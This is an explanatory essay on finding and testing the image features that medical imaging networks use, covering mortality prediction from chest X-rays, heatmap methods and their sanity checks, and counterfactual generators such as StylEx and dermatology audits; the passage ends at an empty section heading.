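# Learning new science from medical imaging networks: finding and testing the features they use

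## What could a trained network know about an X-ray that doctors do not?

A chest X-ray is a picture of the shadows that the heart, lungs and bones cast when X-rays pass through the body. It is the most common imaging test in medicine. Radiologists, the doctors who specialise in reading medical images, check each film for known signs of disease, such as a nodule in the lung or an enlarged heart, and write a report. Over the past decade researchers have also trained neural networks, computer programs that learn a task from examples, to read the same films. Most of these networks are trained to do what radiologists do. A few predict things that radiologists do not normally read from a film, such as whether the person will die within twelve years.

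If such a prediction is accurate, the X-ray may contain signs of disease that doctors have missed. Several researchers have therefore proposed inspecting these networks to find which properties of the image drive the predictions, and adding those properties to medical knowledge. Doctors could then look for the new signs without a computer, and biologists could investigate what causes them.

### How a network learns to read a film

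A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. *Deep learning-enabled medical computer vision* (Esteva, Chou and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual input at around 200 by 200 pixels, so a full-size hospital X-ray has to be shrunk considerably first. A classifier is a network that assigns a label, such as "pneumonia", to the image. The common type for images is a convolutional network, which works in layers. The first layer slides many small patterns of numbers across the grid and records how well each patch of the image matches each pattern. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results, and there are often dozens of layers. Early layers tend to respond to edges and spots, later ones to larger arrangements such as the border of the heart. These patterns of response are the network's internal features. A final step multiplies each of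 the last layer's features by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1.

Training means finding good values for the weights. In *Deep Learning to Assess Long-term Mortality From Chest Radiographs*, Lu, Ivanov and colleagues (2019) did this with 85,748 films from 41,856 people who had joined an American cancer screening trial. Each film's label recorded whether the person later died. Suppose the person did die and the network's score is 0.2. A common measure of the error is minus the natural logarithm of the score for the right answer, which is 1.61 here and would be 0.22 for a score of 0.8. The training program calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, then adjusts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over all the films, many times. Because a network with millions of weights can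 memorise its examples, Lu and colleagues kept another 10,464 people from the trial out of training and tested the finished network on their films.

No one tells the network what to look for. During training, its weights come to register features that help lower the error, which could be something like heart width or a hospital's marker in the corner of the film. No one can simply look up these features afterwards. As Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) explained, a network stores what it has learned in the strengths of many connections, with no single place for any one fact.

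Researchers usually grade a classifier by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, suppose a network scores three patients with pneumonia 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two patients without it 0.5 and 0.2. The sick patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a sick and a well patient (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it. A high AUC therefore does not show how likely a patient with a high score is to be ill. If the disease is rare, most people with high scores may be well.

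### What the labels can teach

The large public collections of chest X-rays, which Esteva and colleagues count at nearly a million films, take most of their labels from radiologists' reports, so a network trained on them learns to predict what a radiologist would write. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* (2024) argues that treating the clinician's judgement as the truth limits the network to the clinician's performance. This is slightly too strong, because training on thousands of reports can average out individual readers' mistakes. But the labels still use only radiologists' concepts. Training rewards the network for finding a sign that no radiologist has noted only if that sign correlates with something radiologists do note.

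Labels that don't come from radiologists remove that restriction. They can come from a blood test, a later diagnosis, a death certificate or the patient's own account. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* cites a network trained on knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported. Earlier networks had predicted the arthritis grade that radiologists assigned. The network's scores accounted for 43% of the gap in pain between Black patients and others, while the radiologists' grades accounted for only 9%. The X-rays therefore showed something that correlated with pain but was missing from the grading scale. The researchers who trained the network could not say what it was.

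Lu and colleagues trained their network to predict death because doctors have little chance to learn which features of a chest X-ray matter in the long run. A doctor may read thousands of these X-rays in a career but rarely finds out what happened to the patients ten years later. In the people held back for testing, the network reached an AUC of 0.75 for death within twelve years, and in a separate trial of heavy smokers it reached 0.68 for death within six. Of the people it placed in the lowest risk group, 3.8% died within twelve years, compared with 53% of those in the highest. Even after Lu and colleagues adjusted for nine findings in the radiologists' reports and ten standard risk factors, including age and smoking, the highest group died at 4.8 times the rate of the lowest.

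It is harder to judge how much of this was new to doctors. Adding the network's score to the radiologists' findings raised the AUC from 0.58 to 0.74, but adding it to the ten risk factors, which require no X-ray, raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.78. When Lu and colleagues mapped the regions that contributed to the score, they found the heart and the main artery above it, but also the lower edge of the breasts and the waist, which show sex and build. Much of what the network took from the X-ray was probably basic information that could have been recorded without one. Lu and colleagues could only speculate that the rest was a summary of general health, not tied to any single disease.

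Doctors may also be able to see a sign that they leave out of the report. In *Radiologists can visually predict mortality risk*, Weiss, Taron and colleagues (2021) gave two radiologists the kind of training that the network had received. The radiologists rated 100 films in each of two rounds, reviewed films knowing who had died, and then rated 100 new films without knowing. Counting named abnormalities did not help them predict who would die, but an overall impression of how far the film departed from normal worked better. On the new films, the radiologists reached an AUC of 0.68, and Lu and colleagues' network reached 0.67. The sample was small enough that the study could have missed a real difference of several points in either direction. Still, two people learned from a few hundred films roughly what the network had learned from more than 80,000. They could not fully explain their ratings,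 and the network's predictions also lack a full explanation. In this case, doctors lacked feedback about who had died, and perhaps words for what they saw, more than the ability to see it.

### Where the hope came from

The idea came before most of the evidence for it. In 2016 Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, asked readers of Scientific American to imagine a network trained on old mammograms, labelled by which women had gone on to develop breast cancer. The network might classify an apparently healthy woman's tissue as cancerous because it had learned to detect markers, "features that we don't know about, but that are predictive of cancer". Vedaldi meant this partly as a warning, since even if the network were accurate, the woman would face a decision about preventive surgery without knowing what her risk factor was. Michael Tyka, a biophysicist at Google, complained in the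 same article that "the knowledge gets baked into the network, rather than into us". Researchers inspect networks to try to recover that knowledge.

A year later, a result from Google made this look practical. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017, published in a journal in 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye clinics take these pictures to look for damage from diabetes. The photographs came from 284,335 patients, and the labels were facts about each patient, most of which eye doctors had not thought could be read from a retina. On 12,026 new British patients, the AUC was 0.97 for sex and 0.71 for smoking. For traits measured on a scale, Poplin and colleagues compared the network's average error with the error from guessing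 the average value for everybody.

| Trait | Network's average error | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.26 years | 7.06 years |
| Systolic blood pressure | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg |
| Body mass index | 3.29 | 3.62 |
| HbA1c, a blood measure of long-term sugar level (999 American patients) | 1.39 percentage points | 1.67 percentage points |

The predictions of age and sex were the real surprises. The networks predicted blood pressure moderately well, but did little better than guessing on body mass index and blood sugar. Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict heart attacks, strokes and similar events within five years. It reached an AUC of 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard European risk calculator, but the test group had only 150 such events, and age alone gave 0.66. Lu and colleagues later noted that the retinal prediction added nothing to the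 known risk factors. The study is better evidence that the retina carries unsuspected information about a person than that it holds a new sign of heart disease.

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) groups the retina and knee results with the later discovery that networks can recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which nobody had known was possible.

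*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, describes a much more general version of the proposal. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.) Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, suggested training a model to predict data, inspecting it to find out what it has learned, and letting people act on those insights. He called this "microscope AI". Hubinger's example is Google Translate, which most people use for its translations. Used as a microscope, it would give them access to all the knowledge of language it must contain to produce those translations. Olah had earlier compared a network to a telescope when writing about pictures of its internal workings. He wrote that we learn something about a telescope by looking through it, but that the remarkable thing is what we learn about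 the stars.

Olah offered this as a safer way to use advanced AI than the main alternative, which is to build agents, systems that choose and carry out actions to reach a goal. An agent whose goal is slightly wrong can do harm before anyone notices. A microscope takes no actions, and a person can check what it reveals before acting on it. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with agents and put most of his hope in other uses of interpretability, the study of what networks have learned. He also expected that models well beyond human ability would rely on concepts that are well-defined but alien to people, which would make the models harder to interpret. An X-ray classifier poses little danger of this kind, but a mild form of the argument applies in the clinic, because a doctor who knows which sign the network uses can look for it on the film instead of taking the score on trust.

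Researchers have since applied the proposal at large scale. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) split the internal activity of general-purpose models of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and blood tests into 4,285 candidate features. Of these, 397 predicted at least one of 141 later diagnoses, after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. Between 55% and 74% of the associations they could test held up in three further groups of patients. Nearly half of the predictive imaging features did not appear consistently in radiologists' reports, but given what Weiss and colleagues found, this does not show that the radiologists failed to see them.

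### Three claims that need separate evidence

People enthusiastic about such results tend to conflate three claims: that the image contains the information, that the network uses a particular feature to extract it, and that the feature reflects a fact about disease. For instance, someone might suggest that Lu and colleagues' network predicts death from the width of the heart.

If a network accurately predicts a label for people who played no part in its training, preferably at other hospitals, then the image contains information about that label. Poplin and colleagues predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in two very different populations, one mostly white and British and the other mostly Hispanic and American, which is about as strong as this kind of evidence gets. But accurate prediction doesn't show which features of the image are associated with the label, or why. For example, a network might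 predict death from a chest X-ray using the appearance of the heart, or using signs that the patient was lying down, as sicker patients often are.

To find out whether the network uses heart width, researchers usually start with heatmaps, pictures that mark the regions a method identifies as responsible for the answer. Lu and colleagues warned that such a map shows where the anatomy behind a prediction is, but not what about that anatomy mattered. A bright patch over the heart could reflect its width, its density or the wires from an old operation. The maps from Poplin and colleagues have a further problem, because they came from separate, smaller networks than the ones that made the best predictions. A more direct test is to widen the heart in a set of films, change nothing else, and see whether the score rises.

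Neither result would establish that a wide heart is related to death. A network may rely heavily on a feature unrelated to disease, such as the hospital's marker, and it may ignore a good sign. Researchers can test the relationship without the network by measuring hearts on new films with a ruler, following the people for years, and adjusting for age and other factors associated with both heart size and death. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019) similarly distinguish explaining an algorithm's decision from explaining something in science. They argue that moving from the first to the second requires knowledge of the field, which no algorithm for inspecting networks supplies by itself.

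A recent study of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity and are not images in the usual sense, comes close to supplying evidence on all three counts. In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) trained a network on more than 440,000 recordings from about 180,000 Swedish patients, with labels from death certificates, according to Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* (2026). The 2.2% of patients the network flagged died suddenly at a rate of 7% a year, and its predictions held up in American and Taiwanese data. So the recordings do contain information about the risk of sudden death, although a referee in the published *Peer Review File* objected that both patients and outcomes were defined differently in the foreign data.

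To find out what the network was using, Obermeyer and colleagues trained a second network to alter a low-risk patient's tracing step by step until the first network scored it as high-risk. Many of the changes were familiar to cardiologists, but a slight slurring of the wave in aVL, one of the twelve standard views of the heart's current, was not. A referee was surprised that a single view should matter so much. Obermeyer and colleagues checked and found that predictive power was spread broadly across the views, while the part that people can see was concentrated in aVL, so the new sign is only part of what the network relies on.

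Another referee pointed out that the sign resembles a known one, a tilt in the heart's electrical axis. Obermeyer and colleagues replied that the slurring adds independent information, about as much as the tilt does. MRI scans of some of the high-risk patients showed faint, diffuse scarring that could slow the electrical signal and produce the slurred wave. Nobody has yet confirmed the scarring with biopsies.

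## How can one see what in an image sways the network?

Obermeyer and colleagues found the slurred wave by altering tracings until the network's score changed. Researchers who study X-rays and other medical images usually begin instead with a heatmap, in which bright areas are meant to show the parts of the image that affected the network's output. Making one requires only the trained network and one image. But there are many ways to calculate a heatmap, and they can give quite different pictures for the same network and image.

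### How to make a heatmap

The simplest method measures how much the score would change if each pixel alone became slightly brighter. If x stands for the pixel values and S(x) for the score, the map is the gradient, E(x) = ∂S/∂x, which has one value per pixel. Suppose an image had only two pixels and the score were 3x₁ − 0.5x₂. Brightening the first pixel by some amount would raise the score by three times that amount, and brightening the second would lower it by half that amount, so the first would stand out six times as strongly on the map. The software that trains networks already calculates gradients for the weights, so calculating them for the pixels takes little extra work.

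A gradient measures only how the score responds to tiny changes in the image. If a network gives its answer a probability close to 1, changing any single pixel may hardly affect the score, even if the pixels together determined the answer. Integrated gradients, a variant of the method, avoids this problem by starting from a blank image x̄ and gradually fading in the real one. It adds up the gradients along the way and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images: E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα. Plain gradient maps also tend to look speckled, so another variant, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the image.

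Grad-CAM, which is very common in medical imaging, works with the network's internal features instead of the image's pixels. In the last convolutional layer, each feature has a coarse grid of responses, often 7 by 7, that shows where in the image it responded. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the response of feature k at position (i, j), and let S be the score before its conversion to a number between 0 and 1. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the score depends on each feature by averaging the gradient over the Z positions in the grid, which gives the weight αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j). The map's value at each position is the weighted sum of the responses there, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j), or zero if that sum is negative. For example, if two features respond with strengths 2 and 1 at some position and have weights of 0.5 and −0.3, the map's value there is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the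 film, which is why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs.

In many networks, the final step averages each feature's grid and takes a weighted sum of the averages. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that for these networks the map is only a rearrangement of the score. Adding up the map's values over all positions, before removing the negative ones, gives back the score, apart from a constant. So the map shows how the score breaks down by position, but it is not independent evidence that the score is right.

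One can also cover part of the image and run the network again. Suppose a film scores 0.9 for an enlarged heart, but only 0.4 once a grey square covers the heart. That patch gets a value of 0.5, the drop in score, and sliding the square across the film fills in the rest of the map. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) uses a more systematic program, ReX. It divides the image into four parts, blanks out every combination of them, and records which of the partly blank images still get the original label. Then it subdivides the parts that mattered, and repeats the process from many random starting divisions. This yields a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the original label when everything else is blank. A stricter version also requires that the label changes when only those pixels are blank.

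Covering part of an image measures a real change in the score instead of calculating what tiny changes would do. But a film with a grey square on it is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may be responding to the square. Kelly and colleagues note that covering also reveals little about an image the network labels healthy, because the absence of a tumour isn't confined to any one patch.

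### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

Even a program that had learned nothing about hearts could produce a heatmap that convincingly traces the heart's outline. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test for this problem. They replaced the weights in a trained network's last layer with random numbers, then did the same to each earlier layer in turn, drawing the heatmap at each stage. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a heatmap that still looked the same could not have been showing what the network had learned.

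Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's layers. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient map that discards negative values at each layer on the way back to the pixels, failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers they randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Its map of one test photograph still showed the outline of a bird after they had randomised many layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original map. A viewer would have noticed the bird and probably missed the change in signs.

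In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The network could only memorise the shuffled labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still produced plausible maps that covered most of a handwritten digit. The maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a picture without using a trained network.

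*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much the first test proves, arguing that the choice of task can confound the comparison between a trained network and a random one. If each picture contains one object on a plain background, even a good method might highlight the object for both networks. On the paper's own tasks, which were designed to avoid this problem, guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient. So a method that fails on one set of images may be usable on another, and one that passes on photographs of birds still needs testing on X-rays.

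Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran that kind of test on eight methods in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, using networks that detect pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around the lung) and pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test for both diseases. So did guided backpropagation, contrary to the earlier result. The criteria for passing differed, which may explain some of the conflict. Arun and colleagues passed a method if randomising the network changed the map at least as much as switching to a different patient's film would.

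Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice, from different random starting weights, and compared the two networks' maps on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. For pneumothorax, the most consistent method, XRAI, scored 0.64, while SmoothGrad scored only 0.18. They accept that two equally accurate networks need not have the same explanation. But such differences complicate the search for new signs of disease, because a region highlighted in one training run but not the next may reflect an accident of training.

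### Do the maps point to the disease?

Arun and colleagues used films on which radiologists had outlined the abnormality, so they could check whether the map's bright pixels fell inside the outline. They scored this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pixel inside the outline is brighter on the map than every pixel outside it.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
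| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the outlines in other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Separate network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Heatmap methods that failed the randomisation test | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The third row is the most damaging because it shows that seven of the eight methods did no better than a single fixed picture of where the disease usually occurs, the same for every patient. XRAI did better, but it was also one of the methods that failed the randomisation test for both diseases.

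Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a larger comparison, which Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and others published in 2022. They tested seven methods on ten conditions and had radiologists do the same task. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but averaged over the conditions, the brightest point of its map hit the abnormality 29% less often than a point chosen by a radiologist. For lung lesions, which are often small, the figure was 66%. Most strikingly, the network recognised films showing medical devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97, yet the brightest point of the map landed on the device only 36% of the time.

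Even with more recent networks, Grad-CAM locates abnormalities less reliably than radiologists do. In a similar benchmark by Chapagai and colleagues, the Grad-CAM peak hit the abnormality in 57.5% of cases for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Radiologists hit it in 88.8%. The results depended heavily on the finding. For the convolutional network, the hit rate was 96% for enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training data, but 5% for thickening of the lining around the lungs at two hospitals in Hanoi.

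When a heatmap misses the area a radiologist outlined, these comparisons cannot show whether it misrepresents the network or correctly shows that the network relies on something other than the disease. For example, a network could detect a pacemaker from the kind of film taken of patients who have one, and an accurate heatmap should then miss the pacemaker. Tests that avoid radiologists' outlines also have problems. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* gradually revealed chest X-rays, starting with the pixels that the heatmap ranked highest, and measured how quickly the network's score recovered. Grad-CAM scored 0.594 on this measure, while revealing pixels at random scored 0.683. The resulting ranking of methods conflicted with another measure and with how the maps looked, so the paper advised caution about the measure.

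### Why "where" is not "what"

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* that most heatmaps have the limitation Lu and colleagues warned about in their own maps. Such maps show where the network is responding but not what it is responding to, because individual pixels have no meaning. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, give the example of a bright patch shaped like a kidney. A doctor recognises a kidney and assumes that the network did too, but the network may have responded to something else in the same place. If a program highlighted a patient's glucose level in a table of test results, there would be much less room for misunderstanding, because the glucose level already means something. Some properties of an image, such as overall darkness, also have no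 particular location, so a map might show them as a faint glow everywhere or as a bright patch in an arbitrary place.

### The "false hope" dispute

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called it a false hope that such explanations will help doctors with individual patients. As Cinà and colleagues recount their argument, explanations can be useful for understanding how a model behaves in general but not for deciding whether to trust it about a particular patient. The doctor usually cannot tell whether the explanation for that patient is sensible and has to rely on intuition. If the heatmap for a pneumonia network highlights the lower left lung, a doctor who sees some haze there assumes that the network responded to the haze, though the heatmap doesn't show what in that area mattered.

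Babic and colleagues made a similar criticism in *Science* the same year. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they called the result "ersatz understanding" because an explanation added after the fact can make people think they understand a model better when they don't.

Later evidence mostly supports the critics on this point. In a randomised study, a University of Michigan team showed clinicians chest X-rays along with a model's predictions and heatmaps. Wiens, a member of the team, told Michigan Engineering that explanations might reduce the risks if they helped clinicians spot incorrect reasoning. But according to Chapagai and colleagues' summary of the study, the explanations failed to offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

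Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a computer could use heatmaps to catch errors. They trained two networks on films from one American hospital and examined about 300,000 decisions by each, at that hospital, at Stanford and in Hanoi. For each decision, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest rather than the shoulders or the corners of the film. At the original hospital, this measure separated the convolutional network's correct positive findings from its false ones with an AUC of 0.48, no better than guessing. The distance between the network's score and the cut-off for a positive finding gave an AUC of 0.65. Adding the heatmap measure to the network's confidence raised the AUC by at most 0.011 at any site.

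Among findings with similar confidence, those with heatmaps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong at the original hospital, but more often right in Hanoi. Concentration on the chest is a crude substitute for a radiologist's judgement of whether a map makes sense, so the study doesn't rule out that a careful reader could do better. But it shows that a rule for trusting heatmaps learned at one hospital can be harmful at another.

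Cinà and colleagues largely concede the point for images. They defend explanations more broadly, arguing that every technology has failure modes and that users can be trained to avoid them. They compare explanations to significance tests, which researchers kept despite widespread misuse. They also suggest that developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before spending money on a clinical trial. They agree that an explanation cannot replace a trial, and that it reveals what causes a disease only if the model was built to represent causes.

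A narrower reply better suits the search for new signs of disease. An explanation used only to generate hypotheses does not have to be right every time. A researcher who follows a bad explanation wastes an experiment, whereas a doctor who trusts one may harm a patient. Lang and colleagues take this position, writing that their method is meant to help people understand models and datasets and may not consistently explain a single prediction. This is compatible with the original criticism, which left room for studying a model's general behaviour, but it requires hypotheses specific enough to test. A heatmap rarely provides more than "something about the heart", which is too vague to measure on another hospital's films.

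### Changing the image instead

A counterfactual image is a version of an image generated to change the network's output. Comparing it with the original can show what changed as well as where. If the output for an X-ray moves from "normal" to "abnormal" as the heart is made larger, one hypothesis is that the network uses heart size, which can be tested by measuring the heart.

Altering an image only to change the network's answer would often change several properties of the image at once, and the most obvious change could hide the others. Lang and colleagues, most of them at Google, therefore used StylEx, a system that tries to change one property at a time. They applied it to eight tasks in chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye.

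They first trained a classifier for each task and tested it on images held back from training, because inspecting a network that has learned little is pointless. They aimed for an AUC of roughly 0.8. The network for chest abnormalities reached 0.97, and the one for low haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) reached 0.79. Two others, for smoking and high blood sugar, reached only about 0.70, so there is less reason to think their features matter.

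Next they trained an image generator. StylEx uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces images, another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. StylEx adds an encoder, which converts a real image into a list of numbers, and the generator rebuilds the image from those numbers. An ordinary generator might leave out a faint detail that the classifier relies on, since the picture would still look realistic. Lang and colleagues therefore penalised the generator whenever the classifier responded differently to the rebuilt image and the original. They also fed the classifier's score into the generator.

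The generator's internal settings are a long list of coordinates, each of which tends to control one aspect of the image. Lang and colleagues shifted each coordinate j up and down by a fixed multiple d of its standard deviation σⱼ and recorded how the classifier's score changed. If s is the list of coordinates for an image, G the generator and C the classifier, the effect of coordinate j is C(G(s + dσⱼeⱼ)) − C(G(s)), where eⱼ indicates that only coordinate j moves. If raising one coordinate lifts the score for "abnormal" from 0.30 to 0.55, its effect on that image is 0.25. They repeated this over many images and ranked the coordinates by how often they changed the score by more than 0.15. They dropped coordinates that raised the score in some cases and lowered it in others.

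Finally, a panel that included engineers, social scientists, an eye doctor and a chest radiologist viewed the strongest changes as pairs of images and short animations. The doctors described what was changing, and the whole panel discussed why it might help the classifier.

### What the panel saw

The table gives the main results for chest abnormalities and for the outside of the eye. Other tasks included recognising race from chest X-rays and sex from the retina.

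| Classifier's task | Change that raised the score | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Larger left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber | Known sign of heart failure and other heart disease |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Wider mediastinum (the area between the lungs) or more prominent aorta | Known sign, common in older people with diseased arteries |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Darker image | Probably a difference in how sicker patients have their films taken |
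| Cataract | Spokes in the lens, or a dimmer red reflection from the back of the eye | Known signs |
| Low haemoglobin | Less visible blood vessels on the surface of the eye | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Make-up use goes with sex and age |
| High blood sugar | Paler eyelid margins | Possibly a disease of the eyelid's oil glands |
| High blood sugar | Thinner pale ring around the cornea | Probably a result of which patients were in the data |

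The first two chest results were reassuring, but the radiologist learned nothing new from them. The darker image was not a sign of disease. (The paper describes the images as darker in its results, but calls this over-exposure in one place and underexposure in another.) The panel suspected that it came from portable X-ray machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to go to the X-ray room and which give more variable exposure. A classifier could learn that unusual exposure often accompanies illness without learning anything about the illness.

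The eyeliner result shows particularly well why it helps to know what changed. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and thicker eyeliner also raised the classifier's score for female sex. The classifier had probably learned to use make-up as evidence of sex, and sex as evidence of low haemoglobin. A heatmap would have marked the eyelids. Doctors check the inside of the lower eyelid for pallor when they suspect anaemia, so they could easily have mistaken such a map for evidence of good medical reasoning. The counterfactual image made the change in eyeliner easy to see.

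The pale ring around the cornea becomes more common with age, and so does high blood sugar, but a thicker ring lowered the score. The photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which refers its sickest patients elsewhere. The panel reasoned that the older patients who remained were therefore healthier than average, an explanation that required knowing how the programme worked.

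The paler eyelid margin was the most promising candidate for a new sign. The link is plausible because disease of the eyelid's oil glands is more common in people with diabetes, for reasons doctors do not fully understand. But make-up, hygiene, medicines and irritants could also make the margin paler, and the classifier was one of the weak ones. Lang and colleagues presented the sign as a hypothesis for others to test and did not recommend it for screening.

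Most of the convincing results were signs that doctors already knew. This is good evidence that StylEx can recover features that matter, but it also reflects how the panel worked, because experts find it easiest to describe changes they have seen before. Lang and colleagues report that some changes were plainly visible in the animations, yet the experts could not describe or explain them. Those changes might be flaws in the generator or the kind of new sign the method was built to find.

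### What the generator adds and leaves out

StylEx cannot reveal a feature that its generator never learned to draw, such as a fine pattern in the lung, even if the classifier relies on it. Shifting a single coordinate can also change two features that usually occur together in the training images. The panel may then name the more obvious feature when the other changed the classifier's score. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that large shifts can produce unrealistic images, and that the method works best on images taken in a standard way, with similar backgrounds and camera positions.

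The problem is worse in microscope images of tissue, where the diagnosis depends on small details. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of the field, warns that generated tissue may contain false textures or break biological rules, such as those for the shape of a cell's nucleus. It concludes that experts have to check the images and that the generator needs built-in constraints on what it may change.

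Kelly and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a generator is itself a neural network nobody fully understands, so researchers are using one opaque model to explain another. A change in the picture may come from the classifier, the generator or the search for an image that changes the score, and it is difficult to tell which.

Their own method doesn't use a generator. For an image labelled healthy, it finds the most similar image labelled diseased and uses ReX to extract the pixel values that were enough for the diseased label. It then places a small rectangle on the healthy image and moves the values inside it towards the extracted ones, step by step, until the label changes. If that fails, it tries a larger rectangle.

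They compared their method with a GAN and a diffusion model (a newer kind of generator) on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin. It changed the label with small edits in 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images, which was better than either generator at the same strict limits. The GAN changed the label of most brain scans, but it turned different patients' scans into nearly the same picture, so a radiologist comparing one of those pictures with the original would have learned mainly about the GAN. The diffusion model sometimes replaced a skin lesion with a completely different one.

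These failures do not necessarily apply to StylEx. The GAN was a different type, ran with its default settings, and learned from a few thousand images at most, while StylEx had more than 280,000 films for the chest task. The comparison also favors small edits, which the new method was designed to make. Kelly and colleagues say the result need not look like real disease, because they want to audit the classifier. That makes sense for an audit but is less useful for learning about the body, since a rectangle of slightly altered pixels gives a doctor nothing to look for in the next patient. A realistic image does give a doctor something to look for, but its realism depends on what the generator learned from its training images.

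### An audit of skin-image classifiers

One way to deal with a generator's possible distortions is to check its results by another method. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) did this in an audit of five programs that classify photographs of skin. Two came from academic research, two were smartphone apps, and one imitated the winner of a competition. All five in effect decided whether a lesion was melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, or something harmless that resembles it.

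DeGrave and colleagues trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. From a single photograph, each generator produced one version that its classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. An earlier form of the technique could also alter features that didn't affect the classifier's output, so they changed the training to discourage this. They also improved how the generators drew fine details such as hair. Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these pairs. Without knowing which image was which, they chose the one in each pair that looked more like melanoma and listed the differences they could see.

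For every classifier, the pairs differed most often in how dark the lesion was, a feature dermatologists also use. The number of colours in the lesion also mattered. But the pairs often differed in the surrounding skin too, including its hair, brown spots, texture and pinkness. DeGrave and colleagues argue that a heatmap would probably have missed most of these features, because several overlap on the same lesion and others spread across the whole photograph.

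DeGrave and colleagues then tested the pinkness result without a generator. They used a formula to shift the colour of 20,260 real photographs and ran the classifiers on the results. Making a photograph pinker pushed one academic classifier towards "benign" and one of the apps towards "malignant", as the generated pairs had suggested. This is much stronger evidence than the pairs alone, and it shows that a change in lighting could alter the diagnosis. But they could run this test only for colour, because they had no reliable way to add, for example, an irregular network of pigment without changing the rest of the photograph.

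The audit gives dermatologists more to do than StylEx does. A StylEx animation shows the effect of one coordinate, but the benign and malignant versions of a photograph may differ in several ways that the dermatologists have to separate by eye. The blinded design and the second reader make their descriptions more trustworthy than a panel discussion. However, DeGrave and colleagues note that dermatologists can miss a subtle change that has a large effect on a classifier. This is a modest limitation for an audit, but those changes would be the most interesting ones to someone searching for unknown signs of disease.

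The audit's findings were also about the classifiers, not melanoma. None of the five performed satisfactorily on a collection of images they had not been trained on. When a classifier is that unreliable, any unfamiliar features it uses are more likely to be mistakes than discoveries.

### Newer generators

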